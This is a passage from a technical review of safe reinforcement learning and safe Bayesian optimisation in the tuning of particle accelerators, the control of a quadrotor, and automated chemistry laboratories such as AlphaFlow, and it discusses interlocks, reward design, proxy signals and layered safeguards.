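For pretraining, the team trained a model on about 27 million samples from more than 63 days of past operation. The model predicts the eight phases from the 14 settings and seven other measurements, and it explained 99% of the variation in held-out data. The held-out data came from the same operating periods as the training data, so this result is weak evidence that the model is accurate under unfamiliar conditions.

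At 73 turns, the team trained one policy from scratch and another that they had pretrained in the model. The pretrained policy reached stable high rewards within a few episodes, while the other learned more slowly and fluctuated more. When the team tested both 12 hours later, the pretrained policy still performed better.

At 89 turns, with only two resonators, however, the pretrained policy's rewards fluctuated widely, and it did not reach the threshold consistently. Haj Tahar and colleagues conclude that the model no longer matched the machine, so pretraining on it taught the policy the wrong responses.

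A lack of data may not fully explain the mismatch, because the archive included three months in which only the same two resonators were accelerating the beam. Another possible reason is that the model predicts phases but not beam losses, so a policy can learn from it how to align the phases but not which settings make the beam hit the equipment. Small errors were especially likely to cause such losses at 89 turns. Chance could also have contributed, because each configuration had only one run of each kind. On ARES, policies that differed only in their random numbers had noticeably different errors.

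The published records are inconsistent about which policy produced the 89-turn result in the table. According to the text of both papers, the policy trained from scratch converged in 114 steps without an interlock, but the tables in both papers and in Haj Tahar's slides label the same run as pretrained. The text is more likely to be right because it describes the two runs separately and gives a reason for the pretrained one's poor performance. If the tables were right, the fastest and safest run of the campaign would be evidence for pretraining instead of against it.

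The absence of interlocks at 89 turns may be due to limits the team set rather than anything the policy learned. The conference paper suggests that the team had given the policy a smaller range of settings in this configuration.

### The operators' own interlocks

Operators also set off interlocks when they prepared each configuration.

| Change in turns | Operators' interlocks | Tuning time (minutes) |
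|---|---|---|
| 72 to 73 | 3 | 10 |
| 73 to 74 | 3 | 9 |
| 74 to 89 | 7 | 47 |
| 89 to 60 | 0 | 10 |

In total, the operators set off 13 interlocks, compared with 67 for the policies that trained in the same four configurations. But the operators set off about ten per hour, while the policies set off fewer than seven per hour even in the worst run. Neither comparison is fair, because the operators and the policies were doing different jobs.

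The operators drew on long experience to move the machine to a new configuration once, then optimised the beam at 2 mA. For 89 and 60 turns, they also adjusted collimators and the extraction magnet, which the policies could not move. After this work was complete, the policies repeatedly restored the beam after resets had disturbed it, at one hundredth of the current. They had to try bad settings to learn. A single invalid phase reading could also cause the team's extra layer to register an interlock.

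The operators were generally faster than the training, as Haj Tahar and colleagues acknowledge. They say the learning curves are not a direct comparison with experienced operators or conventional feedback. The conference paper goes further, describing performance "comparable to manual expert tuning in several operating conditions", but it includes no test in which operators and policies performed the same task. The lead authors work for Transmutex, which has a patent application on part of the method, so a comparison by an independent group would be especially useful.

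### Running overnight

A trained policy might still save work if it can keep the beam tuned after the operators have finished. The team tested this at 74, 89 and 60 turns by leaving a policy in control for about 12 hours each night. The policies no longer learned or explored. The program occasionally changed the settings at random, and the policy had to bring the beam back. None of the three runs set off an interlock.

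At 74 turns, however, the beam losses rose gradually during the night. The reward was correctly higher for a cleaner beam, but the policy only had to keep it above −0.08, so losses could increase slowly without crossing that limit. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought the losses back to almost zero.

For the other two nights, the team raised the threshold to −0.06, and the losses stayed low. This suggests that the stricter threshold helped, but the configurations also differed, and the team did not repeat the night at 74 turns with the new threshold. The team also did not leave the machine under conventional feedback for a night, so the runs show that a policy can correct drifts and disturbances for 12 hours, but not that it does so better than a simpler controller.

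### From 20 to 800 µA

In the last test, the team used the policy trained at 20 µA with 60 turns while raising the beam current in stages over about an hour and a half. At each stage, the program disturbed the settings and the policy tried to restore the beam.

| Current (µA) | Loss before (nA) | Loss after (nA) | Final reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.041 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.046 | 3 |
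| 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.049 | 1 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 0.3 | −0.060 | 3 |
| 500 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −0.062 | 3 |
| 800 | 23.3 | 0.3 | −0.069 | 5 |

The policy succeeded every time without retraining, and its corrections set off no interlocks. This is good evidence that a policy trained with a weak, relatively safe beam can work with one 40 times stronger, which would let a team do the risky part of training at low power.

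Above 300 µA, the random resets used as disturbances sometimes produced unsafe combinations of settings and triggered an interlock before the policy could act. The team left the policy unchanged but narrowed the range of settings and reduced the largest permitted step. These new limits had to come from people who saw that the old ones no longer worked.

The final reward also fell at every stage, even though the losses stayed tiny. If it kept falling at the rate seen between 300 and 800 µA, it would reach the −0.08 threshold at roughly 1.4 mA, below the 2 mA of full operation. This linear extrapolation may be too optimistic, because the beam begins to widen differently at around 1 mA, as repulsion between protons becomes more important.

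Transmutex's planned reactor would depend on an accelerator's beam to keep its nuclear reactions going, and repeated interruptions would put thermal stress on the fuel and other components. Haj Tahar estimates that present accelerators are two to three orders of magnitude less reliable than such a reactor requires. After a resonator failure, the beam would have to recover within a few seconds. On Injector 2, even a correction that works at the first attempt takes about 10 seconds, and the team did not test recovery from a sudden hardware failure.

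## Exploring only where safety is predicted: SafeOpt on drones and accelerators

The policies on Injector 2 learned by trial which settings trip the machine. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues proposed SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt tries a setting only if a statistical model predicts that it will stay within the safety limits. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, the tuning method that the DESY team compared with RL at ARES. Researchers have since used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small drone, and a version designed to tune many settings at once has run on two accelerators at PSI, one of which includes Injector 2.

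### Judging a setting by its pessimistic prediction

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to model each quantity that has a safety limit. For any untried setting, the model gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the length scale, roughly the distance over which engineers expect the quantity to change noticeably.

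Suppose operators want to adjust a magnet current while keeping the beam loss below 100 nA. They know that the present current is safe, with a loss of 40 nA. Before any measurement, the model assumes a loss of 100 nA everywhere with a standard deviation of 40 nA, so unmeasured settings count as unsafe. With a length scale of 1 A and negligible noise, the prediction for a current x amperes away from the present one is

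mean = 100 − 60k, standard deviation = 40√(1 − k²), where k = e^(−x²/2).

The table applies this to three candidates, with an error band of two standard deviations.

| Change in current (A) | Predicted loss (nA) | Error band (nA) | Pessimistic end (nA) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41.2 | ±15.8 | 57.0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 47.1 | ±37.6 | 84.7 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 63.6 | ±63.6 | 127.2 | No |

The predicted loss at 1.0 A is well below the limit, but the prediction is too uncertain to act on. The settings that pass the test for every limit form the safe set.

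Each trial can enlarge this set. If the operators try 0.5 A and measure 50 nA, the prediction for 1.0 A becomes 68.2 ± 23.6 nA. Its pessimistic end is now 91.8 nA, so 1.0 A joins the safe set. If they measure 60 nA instead, the pessimistic end is 107.5 nA and 1.0 A stays out.

SafeOpt also has to find a good setting, so it considers two groups within the safe set. Potential maximisers are settings whose optimistic performance is at least as high as the best performance the model can already guarantee. Potential expanders are settings where a favourable measurement would add new members to the safe set. SafeOpt tries whichever setting in the two groups has the widest error band. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a method that expands the safe set first and then optimises inside it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains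 that a search that only expands the safe set uses many trials to refine its border, while one that only optimises can stop expanding the set before it reaches the best safe setting.

### What the guarantee requires

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several limits at once and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried satisfies every limit. They also proved that, after a finite number of trials, the method finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach, which excludes any better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

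This is a stronger promise than a limit on average cost, because it covers every trial. It depends on three assumptions: at least one starting setting is safe, the limited quantities are smooth in a known sense, and the noise has a known bound on its spread. The last two determine how many standard deviations wide the error band must be on each side:

b = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here, s describes the size of the noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the chosen model. If B is too small, the band is too narrow and the guarantee no longer holds.

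Real equipment can violate each assumption. The theorem assumes that the loss at a given setting is fixed, but *Automatic Control of Linear Particle Accelerators with Machine Learning Methods* (Xu, 2024) lists temperature changes and magnetic hysteresis among the reasons accelerators deviate from their expected behaviour. Such changes can make even the safe starting point unsafe. If warming raises the loss by 20 nA at every setting, the pessimistic prediction of 91.8 nA should be 111.8 nA, but the model still relies on measurements taken before the warming.

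Abrupt thresholds violate the smoothness assumption. A beam may pass an aperture with almost no loss until its edge touches the metal, so low readings at nearby settings don't predict the jump. Which settings the method allows also depends on the length scale. If the engineers in the example had chosen 2 A instead of 1 A, the first measurement alone would have given a prediction of 47.1 ± 37.6 nA at a change of 1.0 A, and the method would have allowed that change.

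Noise causes a different problem because the model predicts the average reading, but a single reading can trigger an interlock. If the average loss is 95 nA and individual readings have a standard deviation of 5 nA, about one reading in six exceeds 100 nA.

The bound B is especially hard to obtain. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call the assumption that such a bound is known a central obstacle to practical use. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that wrong bounds led to significant violations in numerical experiments, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on such a bound.

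Fiedler and Menn's alternative, LoSBO, needs only a limit on the noise and a limit on how steeply the quantity can change. If the noise never exceeds 5 nA and the loss cannot rise by more than 80 nA per ampere, a reading of 40 nA guarantees that the loss will be at most 85 nA after the current changes by 0.5 A. Engineers can discuss this slope more easily than an abstract norm, but they still have to know it, and at a sudden threshold the loss may rise more steeply than any limit they would reasonably choose. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from the data during the search and proves a safety guarantee for this method.

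Many users replace the formula for b with a fixed number. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on their drone, and acknowledge that a constant roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole sequence. According to the model, a setting at the edge of a two-standard-deviation band has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, so thirty independent trials there would include at least one violation about half the time. The actual risk is lower because most trials are further inside the safe set, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is at most δ.

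### Two gains on a quadrotor

The first test on a robot used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone responds to its position error and its speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The score combined errors in position, speed, tilt and rotation with the size of the control commands. The safety limit was a minimum value of this score.

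The search started from a stable but poor pair of gains and chose among 10,000 pairs. It never broke the limit in 30 flights, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the most uncertain pair, which makes the drone unstable. Thirty flights are limited evidence of reliability, since a method with a 5% chance of violation per flight would complete 30 flights without a violation about a fifth of the time.

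In a later experiment with a different controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues scored only the position error and again defined safety as a minimum score. The search moved towards aggressive settings, which reduce the position error but amplify measurement noise. These settings met the safety limit until one caused a serious crash, and the team stopped the experiment. The limit was badly specified because it did not measure what makes a drone crash. The earlier score had given some protection because it also counted rotation and control effort.

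The team added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, only slightly above the 0.4 or so that the manoeuvre needs. With this limit, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and found a better controller with more damping. In another test, the drone flew circles with a one-metre radius. The model took speed as an extra input, so measurements at 1 m/s helped predict which gains would be safe at slightly higher speeds. The team raised the speed to 1.8 m/s without breaking a limit.

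### Searching along lines

The original SafeOpt checks a grid of settings. With 100 values for each gain, the drone had 10,000 combinations. Sixteen magnets with 100 values each would give 10³², far too many for a computer to check.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that avoids this by searching one line at a time. Each line passes through the best setting found so far, and moving along it changes either one magnet or all of them in fixed proportions. The computer has to check only a few hundred points along each line. When the search on one line ends, the method draws another through the new best setting. All measurements enter the same statistical model, so those from earlier lines inform the search on later ones.

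The direction of the line affects how quickly the search finds better settings. A random direction explores widely but may improve performance only slightly. In later work at PSI, the team first made two trials per magnet close to the current best setting to estimate which direction improves performance fastest, then made ten trials along that direction. With 16 magnets, one round takes 42 trials. If the most promising point on the line is outside the safe set, the method may test the nearest safe point instead to learn whether the safe set can grow in that direction.

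Searching along lines can miss safe routes that the original SafeOpt would find. If the safe region is U-shaped, a straight line from one arm to the other crosses unsafe ground, and the search can get stuck. Kirschner and colleagues think this may matter little in practice, especially if the best setting is far from any limit. Using lines also lets operators see the predictions and limits on a simple graph and shorten the length scale if the predicted safe interval looks too optimistic.

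The first accelerator tests took place on SwissFEL, which uses electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Experts selected between 5 and 40 settings to adjust. The main limit was a minimum pulse energy, because the system that monitors electron losses was unavailable. This limit protected the supply of X-rays to experiments, not the accelerator's components. In the reported comparison, the safe version stayed within the limit, and 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, gave a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous setting.

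### Tuning PSI's proton accelerator at full current

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) then tested the method on the accelerator complex that includes Injector 2. They adjusted focusing magnets upstream of the cyclotron to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. Tuning was subject to 224 limits, one for each beam-related signal that could trigger an interlock.

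The team added several safety margins. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, they used the warning level as the limit, and in most tests they kept predictions a further 10% below it. The main version of the method also moved each magnet by no more than a tenth of its range at a time, which helped the accelerator's own feedback systems keep up. A version without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long because these systems needed more time to settle.

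The first tests used 5 magnets and a weak beam of 100 µA, starting from deliberately poor settings. The second tests used 16 magnets and the full production current of about 1,930 µA, starting close to the operators' best settings.

| Method | 5 magnets, weak beam | 16 magnets, full beam |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead (no safety model) | Broke limits at steps 2–4, interlock at step 12 | Not tested |
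| Bayesian optimisation without limits | Interlock at step 19 | Not tested |
| CMA-ES (no safety model) | Broke a limit at step 12 | Interlock, stopped after 50 steps |
| Safe search, one magnet at a time | No violation | Interlock, stopped after 110 steps |
| Safe search, estimated best direction | No violation | No interlock in two runs |

Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES are standard search methods that need no model of the machine. The safe methods did clearly better in the weak-beam tests, though each comparison used very few runs.

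The interlock during a safe search shows how much the model's settings matter. For the full-beam tests, the team used an earlier configuration that had no margin and combined all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that this combined signal changed too abruptly for the model, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. The narrow error band may also have contributed. They used one standard deviation, so even if the model was right, a setting at the edge of the safe set had on average a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. They recommend a larger margin and a shorter length scale, but did not repeat the full-beam test with these changes.

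The policies that learned on Injector 2 set off 88 interlocks with a beam about a hundred times weaker. This comparison overstates the advantage of safe search, which started near a good setting and moved the magnets within a narrow range that operators already used. Safe search also produced one good setting for that day's conditions, whereas the RL policies had to learn how to respond when conditions changed.

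The same paper reports a test on SwissFEL with 16 loss monitors as limits. None of the methods, including CMA-ES, caused any losses, so the test could not show that the limits made a difference.

### From settings to sequences of actions

SafeOpt chooses a setting, measures the result and chooses again. In RL, each action also changes the situation for the next one. The drone experiments had elements of both, because SafeOpt chose only the controller's gains, but the controller used them to make hundreds of decisions during a flight. SafeOpt was therefore training a policy with two adjustable numbers. A neural-network policy has thousands or more, and Berkenkamp and colleagues consider their method mostly suitable for problems with few settings.

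Gaussian-process model-predictive control (GP-MPC) uses the same kind of statistical model to plan sequences of actions. The model predicts how an action will change the current state. At each step, a planner searches for the best sequence, carries out only the first action, adds the measured result to the data and plans again.

Xu, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Efficient Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Online Accelerator Tuning*, tested this in 2025 on a simulation of the ARES tuning task. Planning five steps ahead, GP-MPC reached a median error of 24 µm, compared with 33 µm for Bayesian optimisation. It also moved the magnets less than a fifth as much in total, which reduces the strain on their power supplies. But it started with three random actions, and the team left safety limits to future work.

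GP-MPC has also run on real accelerators. At CERN's AWAKE, Hirlaender, Kain and colleagues used it to control the electron beam's trajectory after a small number of interactions. Ordinary RL had needed about 350 interactions there, which took half an hour of beam time, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026). The team demonstrated limits on the beam's position only in simulation. Exploring at AWAKE also carries little risk, since *Hybrid actor-critic algorithm for quantum reinforcement learning at CERN beam lines* (2022) describes the potential damage from losing its electron beam as insignificant. Halilovic, Appel and Hirlaender report that a related controller tuned beam injection into the SIS18 synchrotron in Germany in far fewer iterations than ordinary RL.

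*Causal GP-MPC* (Hirlaender, Mironova and colleagues, 2026) builds the layout of the AWAKE beamline into the model. A steering magnet can move the beam only downstream of itself, so the model for each position monitor ignores all magnets beyond that monitor. In simulation, this roughly doubled the model's learning speed. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the beam never hit the edge of its permitted region. Noise is given as a fraction of the distance from the centre to that edge.

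| Controller | Training interactions | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted response matrix | None | 92% | 70% | 32% | 10% |
| PPO (standard RL) | About 1 million | 100% | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| GP-MPC | 50 | 44% | 32% | 6% | 2% |
| Causal GP-MPC | 50 | 72% | 74% | 54% | 12% |

Causal GP-MPC learned quickly, but it lost the beam in more than a quarter of runs even with little noise. Its planner enforces limits on the magnets but not on the beam's position, so only the aim of bringing the beam to its target keeps the beam away from the edge. PPO was much safer, but it needed a simulator for its million training steps.

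The paper also reports that Causal GP-MPC had the highest cumulative reward at all five noise levels tested. Cumulative reward is a poor guide to safety here because the reward at each step is minus the trajectory error, a run ends when the beam is lost, and the paper describes no penalty for the loss. A controller that holds an error of 0.2 for 40 steps therefore scores −8, while one that loses the beam after five steps with an error of 0.5 scores −2.5. The early-termination trap thus affects evaluation too. At the highest noise level, PPO's runs lasted 40 steps on average and those of Causal GP-MPC only 17, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

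Adding a safety test to the planner would be harder than checking a single setting, because the uncertainty about each predicted state carries over to the next. If each step had an independent 98% chance of staying within the limits, a ten-step plan would have only an 82% chance. Vignola and colleagues' 2026 method for safe RL handles such sequences by checking policies against many possible models of the system. Before learning begins, engineers have to supply an error bound and a safe initial policy, which play the same role as SafeOpt's smoothness bound and safe starting point.

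## Choosing reactions in automated chemistry laboratories

Self-driving laboratories usually use Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods to which SafeOpt belongs, to choose experiments. Software proposes a recipe, pumps or robots dispense the chemicals, the mixture reacts, and an instrument measures the product. The software then uses the result to propose the next recipe. A few groups have used RL instead of Bayesian optimisation to choose the recipes.

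### Few, slow and costly decisions

The TCV policy sets its voltages 10,000 times a second, but a chemical reaction may take minutes or hours to produce a measurable result, and every trial uses up reagents. Accurate simulators are also rare. *AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) notes that nanoparticle syntheses are hard to reproduce between laboratories and that chemists often cannot identify the intermediate products. A program that chooses recipes for such syntheses has to learn mainly from its own equipment, in hundreds of trials rather than millions.

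Bayesian optimisation works well with so little data. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, call it the most widely adopted method in these laboratories and list RL as one of several alternatives. Eyke, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel multi-droplet platform for reaction kinetics and optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation to choose reactions run in small droplets, on the same kind of hardware that AlphaFlow uses. According to analytica-world's *Self-driven laboratory speeds chemical discovery*, Volk said when AlphaFlow appeared in 2023 that it was the first example the team knew of that combined RL with a self-driving laboratory. RL is still a minority choice, and is most attractive for recipes with many steps, where an early addition can decide whether a later one works.

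### Tuning a spray of droplets

*Optimizing Chemical Reactions with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Li and Zare, 2017) describes an earlier RL system that tuned single-step reactions. The equipment mixed two solutions and sprayed them from a nozzle as microdroplets, in which many reactions run at least a thousand times faster than in a flask. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, measured the product in the spray. The policy used the current settings, the latest yield and a memory of earlier trials to adjust the flow rate (0 to 10 µL per minute), the nozzle voltage (0 to 10 kV) and the gas pressure (0 to 120 psi).

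The team first trained the policy on invented reactions. Each was a formula that added six bell-shaped curves and some noise, so that the yield had several peaks. These formulas contain no chemistry, but they teach the policy how to search. The training objective adds up, over all trials,

rₜ − max(r₀, …, rₜ₋₁),

which is the difference between each yield and the best earlier one. If the first three yields are 40%, 30% and 60%, the total is −10 + 20 = 10 points. Going straight from 40% to 60% earns 20, so a bad trial costs reward even if the policy recovers afterwards.

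The first version of the policy sometimes stayed at a local maximum. Zhou and colleagues then made it choose each new setting at random from around its preferred one. This reduced the average gap between its yield and the best possible yield from 0.062 to 0.039, but slightly slowed the search.

On new invented reactions, the policy came within 0.05 of the best yield in about 32 trials, while CMA-ES took 111. On four real reactions, the policy found its best settings within 40 trials, or about half an hour; CMA-ES needed more than 120 trials to reach the same yield. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the policy with Bayesian optimisation, so the results do not show that RL was the better choice.

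### Choosing the order of additions

AlphaFlow, built at North Carolina State University, grows shells of cadmium sulfide around quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide. The conventional recipe has seven steps: adding oleylamine to keep the particles suspended, adding sulfide, washing twice with formamide, adding cadmium, and washing twice more. Repeating these steps thickens the shell.

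In the first campaign, the program chose one of these four liquids at each step, for up to 20 steps. That gives 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences. In the second, it kept the best sequence and chose the volume and reaction time of each addition, a total of 40 numbers for 20 additions.

The state consists of the last four additions. Volk and colleagues assume that earlier additions no longer matter, but acknowledge that this will not always be true. The state doesn't include the droplet's spectrum, so the program treats two droplets with the same recent additions as identical even if the particles in one have deteriorated.

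After each addition, AlphaFlow retrains two models on all the results so far. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the reward, and the other model predicts the chance that the droplet will remain usable. The program then simulates sequences of four additions and multiplies each predicted reward by the chance of getting that far. If every addition has a 90% chance of leaving the droplet usable, a reward four additions ahead counts for 66% of its value. AlphaFlow carries out only the first addition of the most promising sequence and then plans again, much as GP-MPC replans after each step.

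AlphaFlow also gives extra credit to sequences whose reward is uncertain. SafeOpt avoids settings when it is uncertain whether they would break a limit, but AlphaFlow can try uncertain sequences because a failed trial wastes very little. Each trial starts with a 10 µL droplet in a narrow tube. When the droplet becomes unusable, the machine sends it to waste and washes the tube. Volk and colleagues estimate that this method uses less than one five-hundredth of the chemicals that manual work would need.

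The team began by trying every possible sequence of three additions, and 45% of them failed, ending the run. This happens when, for example, the particles leave the toluene that carries them, or the software can no longer find an absorption peak. The reward model learns a fixed penalty for these cases, so losing the measurement lowers the program's reward, as on Injector 2.

Equipment faults affected less than 1% of injections and ended a few runs. At a rate of 1%, faults would spoil about 18% of 20-step runs. The program records these faults as failures of the recipe, so it can learn to avoid a good sequence because a valve failed.

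### Two rewards that favoured damaged particles

The reward uses three features of the light that the particles absorb and emit. One is the wavelength of the first absorption peak, which rises as the shell thickens. Another is the peak-to-valley ratio, which compares the height of that peak with the dip beside it and is higher when the particles are similar in size. The third is the brightness of the light they emit.

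If the reward is a weighted sum of the three, it can rise while the product gets worse, which is reward hacking. Adding sulfide and cadmium without washing in between greatly increases the wavelength but makes the particles much less uniform. Suppose the sum gives one point for every 10 nm of wavelength and one for every 0.1 of the ratio. Skipping the wash might add 20 nm and lower the ratio by 0.1, for a net gain of one point.

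Volk and colleagues then considered the slope of the weighted sum against wavelength, so that a recipe scores well only if quality improves as the shell grows. This was also flawed, because the first addition of oleylamine lowers both quantities, which makes the slope positive. If the sum drops by 0.05 while the wavelength drops by 2 nm, the slope is +0.025 per nanometre, the same as when the sum rises by 0.05 while the wavelength rises by 2 nm.

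The final reward removes the double-negative error by counting only increases in the weighted sum and treating every change in wavelength as positive. It fits the slope over eight consecutive measurements. However, if the program counts increases from one measurement to the next, ignoring decreases could let it earn reward by harming the particles and then partly restoring them. The ARES reward discouraged similar behavior by doubling the penalty for making the beam worse. In AlphaFlow's second campaign, some steps the program chose temporarily lowered the peak-to-valley ratio but led to a higher ratio later, as the designers wanted.

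### A shorter recipe, and a comparison that favoured RL

After 920 additions, the team let the program use what it had learned. It repeated a cycle of five steps instead of seven: oleylamine, sulfide, one wash, cadmium, and oleylamine again in place of the last two washes. After six cycles, the absorption peak had shifted 26 nm further than with the conventional recipe, and the light the particles emitted was 450% more intense.

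Part of this advantage came from old starting material. The team had used a diluted solution of quantum dots over several weeks, and the conventional recipe stopped thickening the shell after three cycles with it. With a solution less than two days old, both recipes kept thickening the shell for at least six cycles, although the new one still gave brighter particles. The program also had some help from the literature, because although it was not given the conventional order, chemists had chosen the four liquids and adjusted their concentrations for that order.

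Volk and colleagues compared AlphaFlow with Bayesian optimisation by running both on a model they had fitted to data from the second campaign. In 100 simulated experiments, Bayesian optimisation never found 20 additions that kept the droplet usable. AlphaFlow found such a set in its fourth experiment and eventually reached 94% of the best known score.

The two methods had different tasks, however. Bayesian optimisation had to choose all 40 numbers before the experiment began and received a score only if the droplet survived to the end. Even if every addition had an 80% chance of success, only about 1% of such experiments would produce a score. AlphaFlow received a result after each addition. The comparison is good evidence for step-by-step feedback, but weaker evidence against Bayesian methods that also work in steps. Volk and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation may also have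 been at a disadvantage because the model's data came from RL experiments.

They also searched the model for its best recipe, using more than 50,000 simulated experiments, and ran that recipe on the real equipment. The model had overestimated the peak wavelength by 15 nm, and its predicted score was 10% too high. The recipe's real score was lower than that of the recipe AlphaFlow had found by experiment. This is a mild case of the model exploitation that Sonker and colleagues guarded against on DIII-D.

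### What a spectrum can miss

Neither system measures the product directly. Each uses a signal that normally rises with the desired result.

| Signal in the reward | What it stands for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-spectrometer signal | Yield | Better ionisation raises the signal without more product |
| Absorbance at 500 nm | Silver particles about 100 nm wide | Clumps, or many particles of other sizes, also absorb there |
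| Wavelength of the first absorption peak | Shell thickness | Fast, damaging growth also shifts the peak |
| Brightness of emitted light | Few defects in the crystals | More particles in the droplet also give more light |

The first case is the most suspect because the policy controls the instrument's input. A mass spectrometer detects only charged molecules, and the policy adjusts the spray's voltage, pressure and flow, which affect how many molecules become charged. The policy could therefore raise the signal without improving the reaction. Zhou and colleagues note that calibration can convert the signal into yield, but a calibration at one setting may not hold at another. A separate measurement of the collected product would show whether the reaction had improved.

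Mass spectrometry alone also cannot distinguish isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the target. The system classified the step as successful, continued, and ended with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish such molecules.

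AlphaFlow's software reports the absorption peak with the longest wavelength. Separate particles of pure cadmium sulfide, an unwanted by-product, absorb at shorter wavelengths and do not necessarily shift that peak. They may lower the peak-to-valley ratio if their absorption fills in the valley, but otherwise they do not affect the reward. Volk and colleagues closely reproduced the optimised recipe in an ordinary flask, so the result does not depend on the droplet reactor.

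### Hazards that a yield reward leaves out

A reward for yield contains no term for heat, pressure, incompatible chemicals or toxic products, so it can favour the more dangerous of two recipes. Suppose a reaction releases 200 kJ per litre, and warming a litre of the mixture by 1°C takes 2 kJ. If everything reacts at once with no cooling, the temperature rises by 100°C. If the laboratory instead adds one ingredient over 30 minutes and it reacts as it is added, the cooling system has to remove only about 110 W per litre. The final yield may be the same, but a reward for yield per hour favours adding everything at once. Most reactions also speed up as they warm, so the mixture can release heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

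In a 10 µL droplet, the same reaction would release 2 J. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, lists toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry, and notes that small quantities limit the scale of most incidents. This protection disappears when someone scales up the recipe, so the learned policy's success in droplets is no evidence that the larger version is safe. Going from 10 µL to 10 litres multiplies the volume by a million but the surface of a vessel of the same shape by only 10,000, so each square centimetre has to carry away 100 times as much heat.

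Quantity also matters in laboratories run by people. In 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University made about 100 times the informal limit of an explosive compound, and it detonated. The student lost three fingers, according to R&D World.

AlphaFlow handles cadmium salts, which are toxic, and its sodium sulfide solution can contain hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, as it ages. The reward has no term for either hazard. Mixing the sulfide with an acid would release much more of the gas, but none of the four liquids AlphaFlow can choose from is an acid.

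### Where laboratories place limits

The menu of allowed actions is therefore a safety limit. AlphaFlow can select only from four liquids, in volumes of 1 to 10 µL, at room temperature. Milad Abolhasani, one of its designers, told analytica-world that the system could be modified to run any reaction in solution. Each new menu would need its own hazard review, because a reward that measures only the product doesn't account for dangerous combinations of chemicals. Safe Bayesian search could add a limit on a measured quantity such as temperature, but it needs a safe starting recipe and a quantity that changes smoothly.

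A second layer checks each command before the equipment carries it out. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes one they built for the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there places vials in a dosing device with a glass door, which has broken in the past because a programmer forgot the command to open it. RABIT compares each command with a list of rules, such as one that forbids an arm from entering a device whose door is closed. After each action, it checks that the devices are in the expected state and stops the experiment if they are not.

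The team tested RABIT on a mock-up with cheaper robot arms and cardboard devices. It caught every deliberate violation of its rules. A colleague then introduced mistakes that an inexperienced programmer might make. RABIT caught all the errors with doors but missed a collision between two arms, because the arms used separate coordinate systems. The team solved this by letting only one arm move at a time, or by giving each its own space. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example if it leaves an arm holding a volatile substance. The published rules cover doors, containers and settings such as temperature, but not whether two chemicals are compatible.

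The last layer consists of instrument trips and mechanical protection. The Hein Lab's hotplate has a temperature limit in its own firmware. On a pressure vessel, a relief valve or rupture disk releases excess pressure even if all the software has failed. However, these devices cannot remove a reactive ingredient once it is in the vessel, and switching off the heater may not stop the reaction. The check before dispensing therefore matters more here than in beam steering, where an operator can turn off the beam.

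### Proposals and tested systems

Much of the current work on safety consists of proposals. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, compares automated laboratories with self-driving cars and calls for safeguards against accidents, but does not test a system.

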